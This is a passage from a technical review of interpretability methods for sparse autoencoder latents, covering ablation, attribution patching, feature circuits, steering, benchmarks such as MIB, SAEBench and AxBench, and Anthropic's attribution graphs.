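Guo, Li and Chen tested their gradient predictions by removing latents from a model and recording what changed. This takes more care than setting a neuron to zero, because a latent belongs to a sparse autoencoder that only approximates the model's activations, not to the model itself.

### Removing a latent

A layer's activations, h, are the autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error, ε:

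h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + ε

To remove latent i, the experimenter encodes h to get the z values, sets zᵢ to zero, decodes the result, adds ε back and runs the later layers. Everything except the latent's own term stays the same, so the new activations are

h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

Suppose h is (5, 2) and the autoencoder reconstructs it as (4.6, 2.1), leaving an error ε of (0.4, −0.1). If the latent has an activation of 3 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), removing the latent from h gives (3.2, −0.4). Without ε, the result would be (2.8, −0.3), and any change in the output would come partly from reconstruction error. An experimenter can also leave ε out of both the run with the latent and the run without it, so that the two runs differ only in the latent.

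The latent's relevance is then the difference between the two runs in loss (how badly the model predicts the next token), in the log-probability of a particular answer, or in task accuracy.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on four tasks. In the first, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a random sequence of words and copy the word that followed it. In the others, it had to give the label that the prompt had attached to certain words, complete a rule about invented words, or translate a word. For each task, they selected the latents active at the last token on at least 90% of examples, which gave sets of 4 to 78 latents. They then removed each set at that token, using only examples that the model normally got right. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of the same size whose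 latents were active about as often and as strongly as those in the original set.

They did this with three designs of autoencoder. A ReLU autoencoder keeps every latent with a positive score, a TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and Matryoshka Batch TopK is a variant of TopK. Each cell gives accuracy without the chosen latents, then average accuracy without the random ones:

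| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Labels | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Invented rules | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

The chosen latents mattered more than the random ones in all 12 combinations, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the autoencoder. For the invented rules, removing 78 ReLU latents lowered performance by 28.7 points, while removing 20 Matryoshka latents lowered it by 82.1. The model and task were the same, so these results depend on the particular dictionary of latents as well as the model. Some latents also appeared in the sets for several tasks, so a set that matters to copying may matter to other tasks too.

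A latent can contribute to a task without changing the output in the same way each time. A latent that helps with copying, for example, has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents in many contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They could classify the pattern of changes for only 80 of the 239 latents chosen for these tasks. The changes were diffuse for 74 of those 80, and only three latents had roughly the same effect in every context. A test that tracked one fixed token would miss most of what such latents do.

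The rest of the model may also compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, even though the model had been trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour after removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually partial, but it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes exceeded the original effect.

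Rushing and Nanda found that one cause of this repair is normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size before the model computes its output. Suppose the final activations are (3, 4), where the first number favours the right answer and a head contributed 2 of the 3. The length is 5, so the first number becomes 0.6 after rescaling. Removing the head leaves (1, 4), whose length is about 4.12, so the first number becomes about 0.24. If the model had still divided by 5, it would have been 0.2. Dividing by the new length therefore reduced the damage from 0.40 to about 0.36. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that contributed to the repair. They removed heads, not latents, but removing a latent also changes the input to these kinds of later components, so similar repair is possible.

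### Attribution patching

Removing latents one at a time takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once.

It approximates a slower method called activation patching, which compares two prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use "The teacher" and "The teachers" as an example, with the outcome

M = log P("are") − log P("is")

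The experimenter runs the model on "The teacher" but replaces one component's activation, a, with its activation on "The teachers", a′. If δ = a′ − a, the effect of this replacement can be written as a Taylor series:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the activation, and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. To estimate an ablation, the experimenter sets a′ to zero, and the estimate for a latent becomes

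−z · ∂M/∂z

This is minus the latent's activation times gradient, as in the predictions of Guo and colleagues.

The estimate is exact if M is linear in the activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error comes from the squared term, and corrects for it with one more derivative calculation. Attention often makes the estimate inaccurate because attention weights level off near 0 and 1. Suppose a model divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. If a patch reverses the scores, that weight falls to 0.002, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.03. *AtP* (2024) finds that this makes attribution patching miss many important components. It proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

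The accuracy of the estimates depends on what they estimate. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested 1,000 latents in Gemma-2-2B and found that the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.838 with exact patching, rising to more than 0.95 among the top 5%. But the correlation was only 0.36 with the effect of setting a latent to zero, and 0.19 with the effect of setting it to its average, which was not significantly different from zero. A ranking that is accurate for one intervention may therefore be inaccurate for another.

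The errors may also come mostly from a few components. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so measuring a few effects exactly could remove much of it.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find the latents responsible for a particular behaviour and the connections between them, which they call a sparse feature circuit. They trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and treated each latent at each token as a node in a graph. They also treated the autoencoders' errors as nodes, because the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations and might carry information necessary for the task.

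They then estimated each node's effect on M and kept the nodes whose effect was larger than a chosen threshold. They used a similar calculation to estimate how much of one node's effect passes through another, and used a second threshold to select the connections to keep. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore used a version of integrated gradients with ten steps between a and a′.

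To test a circuit C, they fixed every node outside it at its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(full model) − M(∅))

where ∅ is the model with all nodes at their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. On tasks that required matching a verb to its subject, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favours the latents somewhat, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more than one neuron. Removing the error nodes from the activations that pass between layers badly damaged performance, so the latents alone did not explain the behaviour. The measurement also leaves out the first two layers, where components mostly respond to specific words that may not recur in the test sentences.

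The circuits can be useful even so. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by learning either profession or gender. The circuit for its predictions had 67 latents. For each one, a person looked at texts that activated it and at the tokens whose probability changed most when it was ablated, then decided whether it was relevant to profession. They judged 55 to be irrelevant and removed them. The table shows the results on biographies balanced by profession and gender:

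| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The relevance scores showed which latents the classifier used, and people needed descriptions of those latents to decide which ones it should not be using. Removing 55 neurons instead of latents gave only 75.5% accuracy on profession, even though Marks and colleagues chose the neurons using the balanced labels.

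Graphs of this type usually assume that an intervention leaves the set of active latents unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that this is often false for TopK autoencoders. For example, suppose an autoencoder keeps the two highest-scoring latents, and the top three scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. Removing a latent in the previous layer changes the last two scores to 2.8 and 3. The second latent's activation then drops from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 3, although neither score changed by more than 0.2. A graph that keeps the original set predicts a small decrease for the second latent and no change for the third.

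In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, zeroing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then chooses the active latents again. For one pair in Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

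The margin graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's behaviour less well. When Li put the predicted activations back into the model for a subject-verb agreement task, the average error in the output was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard one. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction moves more than the model's own activations do. A change in ε cancels the excess, but Li's test held ε fixed. Much of the switching between latents therefore reflects how the autoencoder describes the activations, not a change in what the model computes. The output test covers one task and one pair of autoencoders. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 for a pair of ReLU autoencoders, where an activation shrinks smoothly to zero.

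### Latents that detect and latents that change the output

People usually choose which latents to steer by reading the texts that activate them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that latents chosen this way often have little of the desired effect on the output.

They began with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to a latent's direction and gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the direction appears to promote. A latent's input score is the share of the tokens activating it most strongly that are on this list. Its output score comes from an intervention. After the neutral prompt "In my experience,", they steered strongly with the latent and calculated

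output score = P(steered) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r/V) · p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the vocabulary size.

One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.822 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Its list consisted of forms of "hair", and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

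Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, input scores were usually high and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. Latents in the layers between tended to score low on both. These latents may still matter, because a latent can affect later computations without promoting any particular word.

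About 60% of latents had output scores below 0.01. Removing them raised the average number of listed tokens in each steered text by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. The same list defines both the score and this measure of success, so some agreement is expected. Arad and colleagues also report a two- to threefold improvement over previously published results on an outside benchmark. Filtering improved less on their own unfiltered latents, raising the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

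Researchers can read some of a latent's function directly from the weights, without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare a latent's encoder weights with the model's input vectors for each token to see which tokens should activate it, and its direction with the output vectors to see which tokens it should promote. They also pass the direction through the next layer's attention weights to predict whether the latent affects what a token attends to or how much attention that token receives.

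By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models promote a coherent group of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents that recognize input tokens were common in the early layers, and latents that promote output tokens became common in later layers. Arad and colleagues had found much the same pattern by steering in Gemma.

They then checked the predictions by ablation. For each latent that seemed to promote a coherent group of tokens, they chose a control latent from the same layer that was active at the same position, had a direction of similar length and did not pass their criteria. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the promoting latent changed the score of its top token more than removing the control changed the score of the control's top token. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the latents that seemed to promote tokens and 0.02 to 0.13 for the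 controls. Latents that seemed specialized for attention also had much larger effects on attention than their controls did. These tests used the text that activated each latent most strongly, so they confirm what a latent does when it is very active but do not measure how much an ordinary task depends on it.

### How active a latent is and how much damage its removal does

Counting how often each latent is active takes little compute, but it does not reliably identify the important ones. Sarkar and Deka tested this on 20 autoencoders of four designs, using attribution patching to decide which latents were causal. The overall rank correlation between how often a latent was active and whether it was causal was 0.24. For three of the designs the correlation was negative, from −0.70 to −0.10, so rarely active latents were more likely to be causal. For the fourth, TopK, it was 0.74, which Sarkar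 and Deka attribute to TopK's rule for choosing latents. The experiment by Hoang and colleagues also suggests that activity alone does not show importance, since their random sets were about as active as the chosen ones but did much less damage.

Larger autoencoders add many latents with little measured effect. When Sarkar and Deka increased the number of latents 64-fold, from 16,384 to 1,048,576, the number that were active with any regularity grew 15.6 times, while the number with an attribution score above a fixed threshold grew only 4.35 times, from 328 to 1,427. But with a threshold a tenth as high, the number above it grew 21.4 times, so the finding applies only to latents with high scores. In their own tests, those scores were also a poor guide to the effects of ablation.

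Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, predicts the cost of an ablation more directly. The outcome here is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved. The divergence is zero when nothing changes and can't go below zero, so its gradient at that point is zero and the squared term is the first that matters:

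KL ≈ ½ ΔhᵀGΔh

Δh is the change in the activations, and G, the Fisher matrix, describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. Removing a latent makes Δh equal to −zd, so the predicted cost is

½ · z² · (dᵀGd)

The first factor that varies, z², depends on how strongly the latent is active. The second, sensitivity, depends on how much the rest of the model responds to the latent's direction. If latent A has an activation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.0001, its predicted effect is 0.005. If latent B has an activation of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.04, its predicted effect is 0.02, four times as large.

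In 303 ablations in Pythia-410M, the predicted effect had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual divergence. Activation size alone reached 0.896, far above the 0.07 that Dhamdhere and colleagues found for channels in GoogLeNet. One likely reason is that Dhamdhere and colleagues measured the score of a single class, while the divergence counts any change to the output, whether or not it matters to a task. When Picozzi looked at one chosen token, attribution patching was better at predicting the size of the effect. A different Fisher-based score was better at predicting what fraction of the change in probability fell on that token, with a correlation of 0.935 against 0.506. The experiment covered 57 latents from one autoencoder.

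Even an exact measurement of ablation damage can give a misleading ranking. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) traced one cause to the extremely large values that language models produce in a few positions of their activations. In some models, these values place more than 90% of a layer's variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from several latents that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, as long as the other parts cancel.

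Suppose the activations are (60, 0), and the autoencoder reconstructs them from two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 50. Removing the first latent leaves (30, −40). The second number was zero before, so the ablation has added a large false signal to the model. This happens because the two latents cancelled each other in the second number, and another training run could produce a different pair.

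Delisle and Tan ranked latents in GPT-2 by how much removing each one raised the loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Removing one of the top 50 raised the loss by 0.0966 on average. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents that pointed even slightly along the dominant direction, the average for the new top 50 was only 0.0130, and 77.5% of them had counterparts. Removing the direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards gave similar results. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the direction is less dominant, most of the top latents had counterparts without either change.

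Excluding those latents also made the ranking more useful for a task in three of the four models tested. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and patched their activations to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. A patch counted as a success only if it also left the preference alone when only another noun had changed. Correcting the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 64% to 65% with either ranking.

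## Tests with known answers and comparisons with simpler methods

Nobody has a list of what an ordinary network relies on, so researchers usually check a relevance score against another measurement of the same network, such as the damage from an ablation. That measurement also depends on choices the researchers make. For an outside check, they can build a network in which a feature's relevance is already known, as Kim and colleagues did for TCAV with captioned photographs, or compare features with simpler methods on a task that has a right answer.

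### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene. Every object appeared in every kind of scene, with 1,000 images for each pairing. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Both networks saw the same images, so a pasted dog should matter much more to the first. Removing parts of the images confirmed this:

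| Test images | Object network's accuracy | Scene network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene alone | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

A good attribution method should therefore give the object a higher score in the object network. Yang and Kim subtracted the object's average score in the scene network from its average score in the object network. TCAV had the largest difference, followed closely by GradCAM.

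They also varied a feature's relevance by degrees, using ten scene networks. In each network's training pictures, every bamboo forest contained a dog, but the number of other scenes with dogs ranged from none to all nine. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The scores from TCAV and GradCAM followed these drops most closely.

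Yang and Kim ran two further tests for false alarms, in which a method gives a high score to a feature that matters little. The scene network was slightly more accurate without the pasted objects, so an object should score lower than the scenery it covers. GradCAM and the plain gradient most often gave the object the lower score. For the second test, Yang and Kim optimized a patch that looked like a dog but barely changed the network's output. Apart from GradCAM and the plain gradient, most methods scored the patch much higher than the scenery behind it in over 80% of images. The plain gradient did well on both tests but poorly on the comparison between networks, so the best method depends on which mistake matters most.

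Yang and Kim claim only that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, not that a method that passes will work on real photographs. Their objects are large and appear equally often in every scene. In ordinary photographs, dogs tend to appear with leads and in parks, and a method that can separate a dog from a bamboo forest may not be able to separate it from its lead. The experiment also establishes only which feature matters more, so a method could pass while getting the size of the difference badly wrong.

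### Trojans that people have to find

A trojan is a hidden rule that someone trains into a network so that a particular trigger produces a wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, four were visual styles applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles produced the planted answer 82% to 100% of the time, and the ordinary objects 31% to 43%.

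Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a pasted trigger. Most of the methods' heatmaps did little or no better than an edge detector at locating it. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would have a harder task, because they would not have images known to contain the trigger.

Feature visualization doesn't need them, because it can start from the class that the trojan produces. The researchers compared nine methods that generate or select pictures, including four versions of feature visualization. For each method, a separate group of 100 people used the pictures to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No method helped people succeed more than 50% of the time, and none reliably revealed the styles. Feature visualization of the class unit was among the most useful methods when a small network generated the image,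 but the standard Fourier version was among the worst.

One of their comparisons combined pictures with a measure of relevance. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the next-to-last layer, kept the ten that raised the target class most, and made pictures of those. These pictures helped people less than pictures of the class unit itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through many neurons together, and that single neurons also respond to irrelevant things. The selection may also have contributed, because it used ordinary test images. Doubling an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so this procedure could easily miss a neuron that responds only to the trigger.

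Planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than the flaws of an ordinary network. The multiple-choice format makes the task even easier, so success on this test would be weak evidence that a tool would work in practice. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating failure as proof that a tool is useless, since their test covers only 12 trojans and one kind of question.

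### Equal relevance, unequal size

In a network trained to report two features through separate outputs, both features matter equally by design. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks of this kind on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, A. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

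hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The networks learned both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained:

R² = 1 − (variation left after predicting activations from the feature) / (total variation)

In *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two neat clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one.

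Suppose, for example, that the easy feature has an activation of 3 or −3 and an outgoing weight of 1, while the hard feature has an activation of 1 or −1 and a weight of 3. Each moves its own output between −3 and 3, but the easy feature's variance is 9 and the hard feature's is 1. Ranking the features by activation size would put the easy one first, while ranking them by the effect of a fixed-size steering step would put the hard one first.

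Lampinen and colleagues confirmed by steering that the network used both directions. Moving the activations along one feature's direction flipped that feature's label, and changed the other label only when the step was extremely large. The hard feature's label flipped with a much smaller step. Part of the imbalance in how much variation the features explain comes from the order of learning. When they trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more.

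Similar imbalances appeared in transformers and image networks, where the number of possible answers and the position of a feature in the output also had an effect. The bias did not always favour the easier feature. Some ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and small networks trained with dropout and the common Adam optimizer slightly favoured the hard feature. These experiments therefore don't provide a way to correct the size of a feature in an ordinary network, but they show that a feature with little variance may be just as relevant as one with ten times more. A sparse autoencoder could leave out such a feature with little increase in its training loss, which mostly measures reconstruction error.

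### Correct directions that never activate

A latent can point in exactly the right direction and still never activate in response to its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction, ignoring sign, so a value of 1 meant the same direction or the exact opposite.

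Bal then presented each feature alone, removed the matching latent and recorded what changed in the output. A well-trained autoencoder had recovered all 22 features, but 2 of the matching latents were never active when their features were present. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 3 of the 18 recovered features had matching latents that were never active when the feature was present. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, but that refers to 17 of 22 matches in an earlier run, most of which had not reached 0.90.

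The two failures in the good autoencoder had similarities above 0.999. The toy network had saved space by storing pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. Suppose feature A is the direction d and feature B is −d. A latent for d has the activation

z = max(0, h · d)

which is 1 when A is present and 0 when B is. Removing the latent can't affect B, because it was already at zero. But subtracting d from the activations adds B. For one such feature, ablation had no effect at all, while steering moved the feature's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. Both measurements were correct, so a latent that is useless for monitoring a feature may still be a good way to control it.

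This failure could occur in any autoencoder that discards negative activations, but a toy network can't show how common it is in language models. In GPT-2 small, Bal tested 83 concepts with a less demanding threshold of 0.5. Seven passed, and one of those had a latent that never activated. Seven is too few to estimate a rate, and the concept directions were only estimates from example prompts.

### A planted circuit beside ordinary models

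*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which lets researchers directly compare success on a planted case with success on ordinary models. One part ranks the connections between a model's components by relevance. A typical task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

For each method, Mueller and colleagues kept between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, starting with the highest-ranked, and set the others to their values on a contrasting prompt. They computed faithfulness, f, with the same formula that Marks and colleagues used for sparse feature circuits, and measured its distance from 1 over all sizes k:

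distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A distance of 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the whole model. One model was also trained to use a known circuit for the same task, which made it possible to measure how often a method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better) |
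|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

A good result on the planted circuit did not predict a good result on an ordinary model. Information flow routes, which compares the outputs and inputs of components without intervening on them, matched attribution patching with integrated gradients on the planted circuit but did worse than a random ranking in Llama. Exact patching was worst on the planted circuit and best in GPT-2. This may be partly because exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, and partly because it tests each connection separately. The two scores also measure different things, since a method could reproduce a model's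 behaviour without recovering its exact wiring.

### Neurons, latents and known variables

The benchmark's second part tests features rather than connections. It starts with a variable that the model might compute, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The experimenter runs the model on "17+25=" but replaces the feature proposed to represent the carry with its value from "30+47=", where nothing is carried. If the model uses this feature in the expected way, its answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

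Mueller and colleagues compared several kinds of feature. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled examples to learn new directions for the variable. For neurons, principal components and autoencoder latents, a separate procedure used labelled examples to choose which ones to swap. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

| Features swapped | Position of the right answer in a science quiz | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
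|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 74% | 75% | 54% |
| Neurons | 69% | 68% | 47% |
| Principal components | 72% | 62% | 37% |
| Autoencoder latents | 55% | 64% | 38% |
| Whole activation vector | 47% | 53% | 35% |

Latents did worse than plain neurons on all three variables. The same procedure chose both, so the difference comes from the features it had to choose from. The low scores for the carried 1 are harder to interpret, because the models may not use that variable. Also, *MIB* tests variables that people specified in advance.

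*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries made substantial gains in this part of the benchmark by using non-linear functions, and gains in ranking connections by combining several methods. The gains from non-linear functions suggest that linear directions may not capture every variable, although a flexible function, like a flexible probe, could also compute part of a variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

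*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. The usual measure of quality, accurate reconstruction with few active latents, did not reliably predict scores on the others. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, were slightly worse at reconstruction than the best designs but led on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity.

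In most designs, autoencoders with more latents reconstructed activations better but did worse at isolating concepts. One reason may be absorption, in which a latent for words beginning with S, for example, fails to activate on some of those words because more specific latents activate instead.

Simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks. One task is to change a single fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its language. A supervised method scored 0.87 on this task, which Karvonen and colleagues treat as a ceiling for autoencoders. But when the task was to identify a concept from a single number, all the autoencoders clearly outperformed the best single channel of the model's activations, which scored 0.65. Two of the measures remove latents and record the effect on a separate classifier, without running the rest of the language model, so they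 test whether latents isolate a concept but not whether the model relies on them.

### Steering and detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoder latents could control a model's output or detect a concept better than simpler methods. The tests used two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of autoencoder latents, which should have favoured the autoencoders.

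For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and reading fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning the model. Autoencoders did worse than the simple difference of class means at both steering and detecting concepts.

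The simpler methods had 144 labelled examples for each concept, while the autoencoders relied on existing descriptions of what activated each latent. Arad and colleagues found that such descriptions are a poor guide to a latent's effect on the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore used labelled data to choose and describe the latents. With this change, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, on the same benchmark. Much of the original gap seems to come from how people chose the latents. But the improved method also needs labels, and working without them is one of the main attractions of autoencoders.

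For detection, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They compared probes trained on Gemma-2-9B's latents with five kinds of probe trained on its ordinary activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and tested it on new data, first choosing only among the ordinary probes and then among all of them. This is a fair test of what a practitioner would gain from latent probes, because practitioners also have to choose a probe without seeing the final results.

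With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. There was also no average gain with as few as two training examples, or when one answer was much rarer than the other, although the researchers had expected latents to help more when data was scarce. Latent probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

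Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on latents, including on prompts unlike the training data, and the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders. A detector can work well using information that the model itself ignores, so neither result shows that relevance scores for latents are wrong.

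### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these comparisons favour simple probes, which work best when somebody has already named the concept and, often, has labelled examples of it. Autoencoders should be more useful for finding features that nobody had thought to name. For example, Marks and colleagues made the classifier of professors and nurses far less dependent on gender without using balanced labels.

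Kantamneni and colleagues tested part of this claim. Descriptions of latents helped them find misleading patterns and wrong labels in their datasets, but once they improved the simpler methods, those methods found the same kinds of problem. This weakens the claim that autoencoders are needed for discovery, although errors in a dataset are easier to look for than an unexpected feature inside a model.

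Planted trojans would make a stricter test because only the experimenter would know the answer. The experimenter could then count how often people found it with an autoencoder but not with simpler tools. Casper and colleagues used their trojans to test pictures and heatmaps, not autoencoders.

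## Feature measurements in commercial language models

Most of the tests described so far used models that anyone can download. Companies can run similar measurements on the models they sell, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of the results.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led to one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight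 commercial model, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In tests on a smaller research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back as "error nodes". They also hold the attention patterns and the normalization at their values on that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, and each feature adds a simple amount to the input of a later one:

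contribution of s to t = aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. If another feature contributes −1 and an error node contributes 1, the total input to "Texas" is 3.

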